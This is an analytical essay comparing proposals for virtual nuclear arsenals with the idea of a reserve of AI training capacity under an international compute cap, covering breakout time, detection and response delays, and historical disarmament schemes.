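# Virtual nuclear arsenals and a reserve of AI capacity under a compute cap

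## Deterrence, latent capacity and compute caps

A virtual nuclear arsenal is a stock of parts, materials and production capacity that a state keeps instead of nuclear weapons and could turn back into weapons within a known time. Since 1946 some strategists have argued that states could give up their warheads and still deter each other, because any state that rearmed would expect the others to do the same. The American writer Jonathan Schell called this weaponless deterrence, and the defence analyst Michael Mazarr developed it in the 1990s as virtual arsenals. Critics answered that such states would race to rearm in any crisis.

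Governments that agreed to limit AI would face a similar problem. Many proposed limits apply to the computation used to train a model, and companies already own millions of chips that could be used for the prohibited training. Unless the agreement required those chips to be destroyed, its larger parties would keep the means to break it and to catch up with anyone else who did. Nobody seems to have published a plan for AI explicitly modelled on the virtual nuclear arsenal, so the comparison has to start from the basics of both technologies.

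### What a nuclear weapon requires

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a warhead and a means of delivery. Fissile material is uranium-235 or plutonium, whose atoms split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons, so a large enough mass sustains a chain reaction. Getting it is the hard part. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and weapon designers want around 90 per cent, which means separating two kinds of atom whose masses differ by roughly 1 per cent, usually in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms from uranium in a working reactor, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly the amount from which someone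 might make a bomb.

The warhead forces this material together, or compresses it, quickly enough for the chain reaction to run before the device blows itself apart. An aircraft, missile or submarine carries the warhead to the target.

Physicists and engineers would still know how to build nuclear weapons after disarmament had taken away the missiles, the warheads and most of the material. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the war that began that year ended with their use, even though they first had to be invented. The United States took about five years to build two weapons. Schelling guessed that India, after disarming, might take a few weeks or less to build one again, depending on how ready it had kept its people and supplies.

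He was nearly as doubtful about the material. Enough plutonium for a bomb, he wrote, would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and only the fear of a whistle-blower could make it doubtful that a government would succeed in hiding it. This argument is persuasive for a state that already has plutonium and holds a little back, although enough for one bomb isn't an arsenal. It is much less persuasive for a state that would have to run a reactor or an enrichment plant in secret.

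After disarmament, a state still has latent capacity, the ability to make the weapon without having it. In a 1976 article, Schelling asked whether India, which had exploded a nuclear device two years before, "had" the bomb. He compared this with asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that Switzerland doesn't really have one but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He concluded that the right kind of answer is a schedule of how many weapons, of what yield, a government could produce by what date, rather than a yes or no. A state may maintain latent capacity deliberately as a hedge, or have it incidentally through civil industry, as when it enriches uranium for power stations. A worried neighbour can find it hard to tell the two apart.

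### Deterrence and crisis stability

To deter someone is to make them expect that an act will do them more harm than good. Nuclear deterrence does this by threatening retaliation. The threat depends on the weapons' survivability, which is their chance of surviving an attack meant to destroy them. A force that could survive such an attack and still retaliate is called a second-strike force. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker can't find them all at once.

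Such forces took deliberate work to build. Schelling estimated that the United States needed a couple of decades to get the vulnerability of its weapons under control, and that serious work began only in 1957. The air force put bombers on airborne alert and gave up its exposed early missiles, Atlas and Titan. It spread out the later Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one.

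Crisis stability means that neither side gains by moving first when war seems likely. Suppose two countries each have ten missiles in the open, and one missile can destroy several of the other side's. Whoever fires first then wins, or at least loses less, and each government knows that the other knows this, so a war can start even if neither wants one. If both sides have second-strike forces, they have much less reason to strike first.

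A state that prepares to rearm in a crisis must also choose whether to hide its preparations or display them. Schelling described strategists as believing both that urgent efforts to raise readiness should go unnoticed, so as not to alarm the enemy, and that they should be so conspicuous that an enemy who saw none could be sure there were none. On balance, he thought, the consensus was to keep mobilization in a crisis to a minimum. But a state with a virtual arsenal has little to threaten with except mobilization.

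### Breakout and reconstitution

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement to get the banned capability before others can react. Breakout time is the time between the violator's decision to do this and the point when it has the capability. The term is familiar from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which negotiators aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough fissile material for one bomb.

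Reconstitution is the turning of retained capacity back into the thing the agreement bans. Reconstitution time is how long a responding state needs to match the violator once it has decided to, and that decision may come late, because other governments first have to notice the violation and then argue about it. The period in which the violator has the banned capability and no one else does is the window of advantage:

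window of advantage = detection time + decision time + reconstitution time − breakout time

Say a violator needs twelve months. The others notice after five, spend two deciding and then need nine to catch up, which makes sixteen, so the violator has four months to itself. Had they noticed after one month there would be no window at all. (The figures are only illustrative.)

If the two sides hold equal reserves at equal readiness, and the violator draws on its own, breakout time and reconstitution time are the same and cancel out. The window is then the time the other side takes to detect the violation and decide on a response. Keeping both reserves at higher readiness doesn't shorten the window, and it leaves less time for responses other than matching, such as sanctions or a negotiated retreat. How much harm a violator could do within the window may differ a good deal between nuclear weapons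 and AI.

### How developers train an AI model

The AI models at issue are neural networks. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input, such as text, to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds in text and the network predicts the next fragment of a word. A program compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks where a program can score the answers.

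Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Nuclear materials are different, because a thief who steals a kilogram of plutonium can't duplicate it.

The unit for counting the work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb puts the training of such a model at

training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

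so that a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The work runs on specialised chips. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, serves as a yardstick, and an H100-equivalent is a quantity of any chips expressed as the number of H100s with the same computing power. One H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand of them would finish the example in about seventeen days. A thousand would need close to six months.

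In any agreement, a limit on total FLOP restricts how large a training run may be, while a limit on the chips in one place restricts how fast anyone could carry out a forbidden run. The second limit therefore determines the minimum breakout time.

### Why computation, and what a cap would be

Inspectors mostly can't measure what a model can do or is disposed to do, though they would prefer to. According to the United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), many properties of the most advanced models are difficult to verify directly even for the companies that build them, and techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything reliably to an outside party. The brief names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify instead. Chips are easier to track than a new algorithm, which fits on a memory stick, because they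 are physical objects and large numbers of them draw as much electricity as a town. Their supply chain is also narrow, since one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

Compute is still a proxy for the capabilities people worry about. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed FLOP cap permits more capable models every year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers to limit capability relative to safety. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, though he proposes no values for the thresholds. This approach is closer to the real concern, but capability is hard to measure,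 which is why people turned to compute in the first place.

Other plans restrict the inputs to AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on inputs and methods, such as limits on computation or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative case for slowing development. It also argues that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computation of the step before, so a developer who gives up a large share of its computation loses less ground than one might expect. If that holds, a state that trained 20 per cent above an agreed limit would gain very little. It would have to exceed the limit several-fold to make cheating worth the risk, and that would be easier to notice.

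Governments already use training computation in law to trigger duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and puts extra obligations on its developer. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that models above a defined threshold undergo outside testing and that the state have the power to block their release, as Ryan recounts in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). A compute cap is stricter than either, because it sets an agreed limit that nobody may exceed on the computation used to train a model, on the chips held in one place, or on both.

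An AI reserve is the capacity for training above the cap that states party to an agreement openly keep but do not use for that purpose. The term is not established. A similar idea appears in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, which would put large clusters of chips in monitored facilities. Unlike a warhead pit in a vault, the chips in a reserve can do other work in the meantime, such as running existing models for hospitals and banks. The reserve would therefore be partly a by-product of ordinary computing, even if the treaty described it as deliberate.

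### The political situation in December 2026

No international compute cap is in force. Pressure for a slowdown grew during 2026, much of it from inside the industry. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed in September and included coordination with authoritarian governments among its steps, but his November essay called stopping or pausing development both infeasible and undesirable. On the day he published that essay, 30 November, it became public that Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible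 limits on how far a superintelligence might exceed human abilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Governments have done less. The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover methods of testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these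 steps limits training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Any government considering a compute cap would want to know what happens when somebody cheats. Inspectors can report a violation but can't undo it. The strategists who proposed virtual nuclear arsenals answered that the other parties could rebuild their weapons, and that knowing this would deter cheating. Can states enforce a ban by holding capacity in reserve, or does the reserve give each of them a reason to use it first?

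## Proposals to replace weapons with the ability to rebuild them

### Internationally owned plants

The first proposal came in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when a US State Department committee issued a plan for the international control of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named after the committee's chairman, Dean Acheson, and the leader of its technical advisers, David Lilienthal, proposed an Atomic Development Authority attached to the United Nations. The Authority would have run all the dangerous work in the field, from obtaining raw uranium to making fissile material. Once the plan was fully working, no state would have owned atomic weapons or the material for them.

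The plants still had to be located in some country, and the committee didn't think anyone could prevent that country's army from seizing them. It said a United Nations guard might be desirable, but expected it to be "little more than a token". It therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, other states could take over similar ones on their own.

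The Authority's charter would specify where its plants and stockpiles went. Some plants would generate electricity as well as fissile material, so countries short of coal or water power would want them, but the committee wanted to allocate them among countries to maintain a strategic balance. Each host country could then choose the site. The committee also wanted stockpiles kept small and, where possible, diluted so that nobody could quickly turn them into bombs. It estimated that even after a seizure, a state would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

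A seizure of this kind happens in full view, so other governments detect it almost immediately. If the plants are also evenly matched, the violator's advantage lasts only until those governments decide how to respond. A secret plant would take longer to detect. This is one reason the Authority's first job was to be controlling raw materials, since a hidden plant can't operate without uranium.

The plan would have taken some years to produce a balance between countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* told its American readers that the United States would have such plants on its territory throughout the transition, and so would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. This made the plan more attractive in Washington and presumably less attractive in Moscow. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed.

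### Kahn's mobilization base

According to Christopher Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, strategists then largely forgot the idea of balanced plants. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), he traces the history of these proposals and finds the next version in the work of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist with very little interest in abolishing nuclear weapons.

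In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn discussed what he called a preattack mobilization base, industrial capacity that a country prepares in peacetime so it can expand its forces quickly. He thought one of its main benefits might be to arms control. In a later book he explained that a country able to react quickly to a violation could safely accept an agreement with some loopholes, because breakout would not benefit the violator. Soviet leaders would know that cheating meant an accelerated arms race against American industry.

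Kahn wanted states to have this capacity to mobilize alongside a substantial arsenal. Twenty hidden weapons would barely change the balance if each side already had a thousand, but they could be decisive in a disarmed world. (The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is Kahn's.) In his scheme, mobilization corrects an imbalance between armed states, and no state has to rely on it alone for deterrence.

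### Weaponless deterrence

Jonathan Schell gave the ability to rebuild weapons a much larger role. As Ford recounts, Schell objected that earlier disarmament plans seemed to require a world government, which almost nobody wanted to found. In *The Abolition* (1984) he argued that states could disarm without one because they would still know how to build the bomb. In his phrase, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". If one state suddenly built an arsenal, he reasoned, the states it threatened would build their own, restoring something like the existing balance of terror. Knowing this, no state would have reason to start.

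The phrase is a little misleading, because Schell didn't mean to rely on equations. His agreement would have permitted and regulated considerable preparations for making nuclear arms, and the parties would have kept themselves at a defined state of readiness. Ichimasa (一政), in *仮想的核戦力概念と「核兵器のない世界」* (2011), a Japanese study of the virtual arsenal concept, gives the figures Schell had in mind. A state might need eight weeks to put at least 200 warheads on cruise missiles, or six weeks to put 100 on military aircraft. Schell wanted the delay because he thought it would make relations between the parties more stable.

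Schell's idea grew out of an observation in his earlier book, *The Fate of the Earth*, that annihilation was potentially a moment away. If governments took the warheads off the launchers, annihilation would be as far away as the time needed to put them back. If they dismantled the warheads too, it would be months or years away. McFarlane (1984), reviewing *The Abolition* for a Canadian peace newspaper, valued this observation but disliked that Schell now offered the same interval to military planners as time to rearm if disarmament failed. McFarlane found disarmament that rested on continued deterrence unappealing.

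Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, was harsher. In a review for The New York Review of Books, he reduced the book's message to "agree to agree". A reader, John Clarke, wrote in to complain that Zuckerman had ignored the central argument, which was that states able to rearm in about a month didn't need the weapons themselves. Zuckerman replied that the nuclear powers weren't prepared to dismantle anything, and that a country that had got rid of all its weapons could not possibly rearm in a month.

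His political point was fair in 1984 and would be fair now. His technical point is weaker because it leaves out the preparations that Schell's agreement would have allowed, though it does show how much the scheme depends on them. A country with machined plutonium parts, tested designs and a trained workforce might well meet an eight-week schedule, while one that had kept only its physicists and power reactors would not. Both could claim to have abolished nuclear weapons while retaining the knowledge to build them.

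Schell later argued that countries should keep reducing this capacity after abolition. In *The Power of Abolition*, his contribution to a debate published in 2009, he wrote that nations' latent capacity "can never be entirely erased", but he proposed steps "below zero", ending with a law that would make possessing nuclear weapons a crime against humanity. He conceded that if a country like Russia broke the agreement, the others could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms.

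### Smaller arsenals after the Cold War

By 1990 the American armed forces expected to shrink, and two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, wrote a paper on how to do it safely. Ford quotes their argument that a "developed and demonstrated potential" to produce a weapon should count as a product in its own right. In what they called virtual deployment, a country would develop a system to a chosen point short of fielding it and hold it there, moving the point if the world became more or less dangerous. Small standing forces would cover immediate needs. Gold and Wagner wrote about armaments in general but noted that some countries already seemed to run their nuclear research this way.

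Gold and Wagner included the word "demonstrated" because they wanted rivals to see what the country could build and conclude that a new build-up would gain them nothing. A prototype kept secret in a laboratory might be just as useful in a war, but it would not deter anyone beforehand.

In 1993 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in a study for the US Air Force. One of its scenarios, "virtual abolition", combined intrusive international inspection with a virtual nuclear arsenal, meaning the capacity to produce weapons. Despite the name, the major powers would have kept a small number of real weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands. Two of the study's writers, Roger Molander and Peter Wilson, wrote elsewhere that the United States and other major powers would plan to use this capacity to rebuild "many hundreds or even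 one or two thousand nuclear weapons" within months.

Michael Mazarr's 1997 edited book, *Nuclear Weapons in a Transformed World*, described virtual arsenals as a way to take every nuclear weapon out of operational service by partly dismantling it. States would store missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, and would threaten to assemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

His work also contains a plan for getting there, which Ichimasa sets out in three stages:

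1. Every declared nuclear power keeps some operational weapons, on submarines and mobile missiles.
2. Each removes guidance systems and takes similar steps, so that readiness gradually falls.
3. No assembled nuclear weapon exists anywhere.

Mazarr accepted that, early in the transition, the United States and Russia might each need 200 to 300 weapons on a small submarine force, and the other nuclear powers about 100. He also wanted to ban strategic missiles of intermediate range or longer, because a surprise attack with them could cripple a country's ability to rebuild. This seems to conflict with his list of stored components, which includes missiles. Perhaps he meant shorter-range missiles, or relied on aircraft.

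Mazarr expected two pressures to hold the arrangement together. The parties would watch each other and match any rebuilding they found, which is Schell's mechanism. A violator would also risk the former nuclear powers abandoning the agreement and restoring their full forces. According to Ichimasa, Mazarr had set out the advantages two years earlier, in his 1995 article "Virtual Nuclear Arsenals": nuclear weapons would matter less in world politics, nobody could launch one by accident or against orders, and it would be easier to stop them spreading. Most of these benefits begin when governments take the weapons apart, even if they never destroy the parts.

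Ford's own term is "countervailing reconstitution", which he introduced in 2007 at a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that allows only five states to have nuclear weapons. It means deliberately keeping the capacity to produce these weapons, so that at least some states can respond if another starts production or turns out to have a hidden cache. In a speech for the US government that year, he suggested that this might have to be part of deterring breakout from a world without nuclear weapons. He specified no schedule or number of warheads, and he presented his 2010 paper as an assessment of the idea. He had become more doubtful by the time of Ford (2011), *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, in which he concluded that the idea was most promising as a way to make nuclear powers more comfortable with smaller arsenals, and that it was a poor guide to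 eliminating them.

### What the proposals have in common and where they part

| Proposal | What states keep | Who holds it | Time to rebuild | Resulting weapons | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946 | Plants and small, diluted stockpiles | An international authority, with plants spread among countries | A year or more after seizure | Enough to affect a war | Zero |
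| Kahn, 1960 | Industry ready to expand, beside a large arsenal | The United States, chiefly | Quick, but no figure | No figure | Arms limits between armed states |
| Schell, 1984 | Regulated preparations for manufacture | The parties to an abolition agreement | Six or eight weeks | 100 on aircraft or 200 on cruise missiles | Zero |
| Gold and Wagner, 1990 | Weapons developed to a point short of deployment, beside small forces | The United States, chiefly | Chosen in advance and adjustable | No figure | Smaller forces of every kind |
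| RAND, 1993 | Production capacity, beside a small arsenal | The major powers | Months | Many hundreds to 2,000 | Smaller arsenals |
| Mazarr, 1995 and 1997 | Warheads, missiles, guidance sets and fissile material in storage | All nuclear powers | Days or weeks | A few dozen | No assembled weapons |
| Ford, 2007 and 2010 | Production capacity | Some states, presumably the five recognised nuclear powers | "Relatively quickly" | No figure | Zero as a possibility, smaller arsenals as the likelier use |

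Under Schell's agreement, or Mazarr's third stage, the capacity to rebuild is the only nuclear deterrent left, so a country would have none if an attack destroyed that capacity or its factories failed when needed. The RAND scheme leaves each major power some finished weapons in the meantime. Schelling's criticism that a disarmed world would race to rearm is therefore a fundamental problem for Schell's plan but a less serious one for RAND's.

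The size of the rebuilt force also depends on its purpose. A few dozen weapons might persuade a violator that using its own would be suicidal. RAND's figure of two thousand is more than that purpose requires, but it makes sense as insurance against the return of a rival with a Cold War arsenal. Building that many would require a far larger industry, which would cause other states some concern.

The proposals also changed on who would own the plants. The 1946 committee thought it intolerable for any state to own them, so under its plan a government would have had to seize them publicly before it could start making weapons. Everyone after Kahn assumed that states would own their reserves, which is more realistic because governments have never shown much willingness to hand over such facilities. But a government that already runs the factory can start quietly, so inspectors have to detect weapons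 work that a seizure would have made obvious.

### Deliberate and incidental latency

Ford calls deliberate latent capacity Tier One and incidental latent capacity Tier Two. All the proposals in the table belong to Tier One, except perhaps the 1946 proposal. Its plants would have served peaceful purposes, but the planners made deliberate use of their location.

Tier Two is much larger than Tier One. Contributors to Mazarr's book estimated in 1997 that as many as 40 countries were technically capable of building nuclear weapons, 65 operated reactors, and 22 possessed or controlled separated plutonium. Most of these countries had no weapons programme and could not have produced an arsenal in days or weeks. A reactor operator would still have to do most of the work, whereas a Tier One state has done nearly all of it before. Ford expected a world in which countries kept complete but inactive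 weapons factories to work quite differently from one in which they could only divert civil technology.

The tiers differ partly in intention, which can change while the equipment stays the same. Ichimasa describes states that fit neither tier neatly. They have assessed their ability to build the bomb and know that they could, but choose to remain without it. Sweden studied its options in detail during the Cold War. In Japan, some writers argued for keeping the option open in case the country's security ever required nuclear weapons. If one government builds a reprocessing plant for fuel and a later one values it partly as a hedge, the plant has moved from Tier Two towards Tier One, but inspectors could not detect the change at the site.

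Ford argues that the subject is worth studying even if every proposal for a deliberate reserve fails, because incidental capacity to rebuild weapons will remain after any disarmament. This incidental capacity also makes a strict ban on reserves harder to defend, since the ban would remove the former nuclear powers' specialised factories and leave an advantage to whichever country had the largest civil industry.

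### De-alerting, reserve warheads and irreversible disarmament

Three other policies are similar enough to a virtual arsenal that governments and commentators often confuse them with it. The first, de-alerting, lengthens the time needed to launch weapons that still exist. The reason for it, according to a 1997 article in Scientific American, was that years after the Cold War the United States and Russia could still launch thousands of warheads at each other on minutes' notice, and Russian warning crews had once had to interpret the launch of a scientific rocket from Norway without having received notice of it. Removing a guidance set or storing a warhead away from its missile gives people more time to discover that a warning is false.

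Ford calls de-alerting and reconstitution analytical siblings, since both rely on forces that need work before anyone can use them. The practical difference is whether a complete warhead exists. After de-alerting, a technician has to mount an existing warhead, whereas reconstitution requires someone to make one, or at least assemble it from parts that may be hundreds of kilometres apart. Mazarr's proposal has elements of both, because his definition gives taking warheads off missiles as an example of dismantling, while his final stage allows no assembled weapons.

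A reserve stockpile consists of finished warheads that a state has removed from its missiles and aircraft and put in storage, as the United States has done since the 1990s, so it differs from the ability to rebuild weapons. The Nation objected when the United States insisted on storing weapons that a treaty with Russia had supposedly reduced, arguing that this introduced a new note of suspicion between the two countries. The objection shows how a hedge looks from outside, but it concerns existing bombs rather than the capacity to make them. Ford blurred this distinction in a 2007 speech by citing the stored warheads as evidence that the United States already practised reconstitution. They are evidence that military planners will accept a delay, but not that they would accept having only the factory.

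A virtual arsenal is close to the opposite of irreversible disarmament. Disarmament diplomats have long held that reductions should be hard to undo, so a state that gives up its weapons should also give up the dedicated means of rebuilding them. Ichimasa writes that the virtual arsenal is fundamentally at odds with this requirement, and reports that supporters of disarmament also object that it legitimises nuclear threats and makes the division between nuclear and other states permanent. The German scholar Harald Müller, whom Ford quotes, added that it would preserve a class of "arsenal-keepers" with an interest in preventing final abolition.

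Müller would accept virtual arsenals as a temporary stage. That seems sensible in principle, but the people who maintain the factories would influence when the stage ends, and so would every government that had come to depend on them. The objection also concerns the purpose of disarmament. Dismantling the warheads would largely satisfy someone who chiefly fears accidental war, but it would do very little for someone who objects to a few states having a special right to nuclear weapons, since the same states would keep a special right to rebuild them.

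### Britain as a test case

Most of these schemes require agreement among all the nuclear powers, but David James Gill argued in *Better late than never* that Britain could adopt a virtual arsenal alone. He cited British ministers' speeches of 2007 and 2008 about becoming a "disarmament laboratory", and proposed that the country's Trident submarines remain at sea with their warheads disassembled. The crew would keep the nuclear cores and detonation sets apart from the missiles and assemble the warheads on board if the government ordered it.

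Gill thought this process would take decades. Britain had taken a small step in 1994, when it stopped aiming its missiles at particular targets. After separating the components, it could dismantle the weapons more thoroughly, and eventually it might divide one weapon between two submarines so that neither could use it alone. His model was India, whose weapons he described as largely disassembled, although India had been moving from latent capacity towards an arsenal and Britain would be doing the reverse.

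His strongest argument is that virtual arsenals would reduce the risk of accidents. The British authorities had acknowledged at least twenty incidents involving nuclear weapons between 1960 and 1991, and nobody can accidentally launch a missile whose warhead has been taken apart. This benefit doesn't depend on what any other government believes. Even Colin Gray, a strategist who thought virtual arsenals were a thoroughly bad idea, granted that a virtual arsenal would not explode by accident.

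Gill's other claims depend more on other governments. He hoped that they would imitate Britain, but admitted that Britain would be reluctant to let inspectors into its nuclear facilities and so would struggle to prove that it had changed anything. On cheating, he pointed out, correctly, that Britain would have signed no agreement that anyone could cheat on. Gill's submarines would deter an attack on Britain, but without an agreement they could not enforce a ban, which is what Schell wanted the capacity to rebuild to do.

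It is doubtful whether the first stage counts as a virtual arsenal. Everything needed for a weapon would be within a few metres of the missile, and Gill conceded that critics could fairly ask whether it offered more than a brief delay, though he gave no figure for it. He argued that crews could do the assembly at sea because they already replace guidance sets and warhead batteries during maintenance, but fitting a nuclear core is a more serious job than changing a battery. His plan meets the requirement that no complete warhead exist, but it looks more like de-alerting when judged by how long the country would be without one.

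The plan also depends on a submarine force that enemies can't find, which most countries lack. Gill acknowledged this and treated it as a reason for Britain in particular to go first. Stores and workshops on land would be in known locations.

Gray had mocked the concept by asking whether anyone would settle for "virtual wealth". Gill replied that everyone does, since money works only because people trust it and hardly anyone wants to return to barter. This is a good retort, but perhaps less reassuring than he intended, because banks depend on the same trust and fail when too many depositors try to withdraw their money at once.

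## The argument that the ability to rebuild deters cheating

Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, observes that weaponless deterrence relies on the same thinking people normally use to dismiss disarmament, namely that states have to look after their own security. Written out, Schell's argument has five premises:

1. Other states notice a breach in time.
2. They decide to respond by rebuilding.
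3. They match the violator before it can exploit its lead.
4. The violator broke the agreement to gain an advantage over them.
5. It foresees all of this before it starts.

If all five hold, a violator gains a brief lead that it can't use, and then its rivals rebuild their bombs. Whether the violator would mind losing its lead depends on its motives, which a faster response can't change.

### The window of advantage

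In symbols, the window of advantage is

W = D + C + R − B

where D is the detection delay, C the decision time, R the responder's reconstitution time and B the violator's breakout time. A negative result means that the responder finishes first.

Suppose two states can each rebuild in 60 days. One starts in secret, and the other notices after 20 days and takes 10 more to decide. The violator has weapons on day 60 and the responder on day 90, so W is 30 days. If the violator has rehearsed the work and cut its own time to 40 days, W rises to 50. A violator that reveals finished weapons it has hidden all along leaves nothing to detect and has nothing to build, so D and B are both zero. The others still need 10 days to decide and 60 to build, which gives it 70 days. (The figures are invented, though 60 days is close to Schell's eight weeks.)

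At equal rebuilding speeds the window is D + C, and the responder could close it only by rebuilding faster than the violator, in 30 days instead of 60 in the first example. But only one of two rivals can be the faster one. If state X needs x days to rebuild and state Y needs y, X's window if it cheats first is D + C + y − x, and Y's is D + C + x − y. The two windows always add up to 2(D + C). If X halves its time to 30 days while Y stays at 60, Y's window disappears but X's grows from 30 days to 60. A state that speeds up its rebuilding therefore shortens its rival's window and lengthens its own by the same amount, while better inspection and quicker decisions shorten both.

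Hidden weapons are an exception because the window is then C + R, so a responder that can rebuild quickly is better off whatever the violator's factories can do. With 10 days to decide, Schell's eight weeks would leave a window of 66 days, while Mazarr's stored components would leave 17 days if they took a week to assemble. The right level of readiness therefore depends partly on whether governments fear hidden warheads more than a secret start.

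R also depends on what counts as matching. On day 90 the responder may have one warhead, while the violator has had a month to build more. That would matter to a government that wanted parity rather than a few weapons for retaliation. Production rates also differ between countries. Ford cites a paper by James Acton and two co-authors on warhead cores, called pits. Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built its own once and then monitored them, so Russia can probably make far more pits in a year. If the two countries disarmed but kept their pit plants, they would take different amounts of time to rebuild an arsenal of any size.

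### Noticing a breach

The countries with nuclear weapons have produced plutonium and highly enriched uranium for decades, and they can't account for all of it. *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* (Ford 2011) puts the uncertain amount at enough for thousands of weapons. Most of it has probably ended up in the crevices of old plants, some since demolished, or in the environment. Inspectors could not be sure of that, and better accounting in future would not help them with material already missing. A government that joined an agreement intending to cheat could keep some material and let everyone assume it was lost.

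Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, thought nuclear weapons had kept the peace. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he wrote that any nuclear country with sensible leaders would cheat on an agreement to eliminate them, because warheads are small, light and easy to hide. Since some states might cheat, he argued, all would have a strong reason to. Herman Kahn had assumed much the same in 1960.

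If they were right, some warheads would remain despite the ban. But a violator that revealed its hidden warheads would face others who could reveal theirs, so R would be close to zero and the window would shrink to the time taken by the decision, 10 days in the example. This would deter a violator only if it suspected that the other warheads existed, and each state would then be relying on the weapons the agreement was meant to remove.

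Some supporters of virtual arsenals cite the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons even though laboratories all over the world have technology that could make them. But as Ford points out, the treaty has no system of verification or enforcement, and some members have secretly kept weapons programmes. The treaty is good evidence that governments will sign a ban on something many of them could make, but poor evidence that anyone would catch a violator, let alone within 20 days.

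### Deciding to respond

Detecting a violation achieves little if the inspectors' governments would rather not know about it. David Kay, who led weapons inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, wrote in a chapter quoted by Ford that the verification process is "often twisted to avoid finding violations", because a confirmed violation forces politicians into choices they dislike. Between the wars, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. In the 1990s, American officials overlooked Chinese transfers of weapons technology. Under an agreement backed by virtual arsenals, confirming a violation could mean restarting the production of nuclear weapons, so Kay expected governments to try very hard not to confirm one.

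Peter Wilson, one of the RAND writers, similarly doubted that any American president would restart production in response to anything but the most extraordinary threat, if doing so would prompt countries around the world to build weapons too. Philip Zelikow, an American historian and official, considered the possibility that a violator would threaten a biological attack to stop others from rebuilding. Mazarr thought that dictatorships might decide faster than democracies, where legislatures and pressure groups can obstruct decisions. Laws might also slow rebuilding. Some American weapons experts doubted that their country could legally resume underground testing anywhere, although a president could perhaps waive the rules in a grave crisis.

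These delays can easily be longer than the technical ones. If the responder in the first example spent 60 days hoping for an innocent explanation instead of 10, the window would grow from 30 days to 80. A potential violator will also plan on a long C if past governments took months or years to admit what their inspectors had found. The agreement may then fail to deter it, even if the response this time would have been quick.

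Kay's objection can be partly answered. His examples involve evidence that officials could explain away, and nobody could explain away a government's announcement that it had twenty warheads. His objection therefore applies only to secret rebuilding, but the announcement case already has the longest window of the three.

A treaty that made the response automatic would reduce C. In the Hoover Institution's *The War That Must Never Be Fought* (2015), the former American diplomats James Goodby and Steven Pifer list an enforcement mechanism that responds "rapidly and effectively" as one condition for a world without nuclear weapons. On Kay's reasoning, however, an automatic response might increase D, because a finding that committed every party to rearm would be even harder to make than one that left them a choice. Milder first steps, such as sanctions or extra inspections, would be easier to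 trigger.

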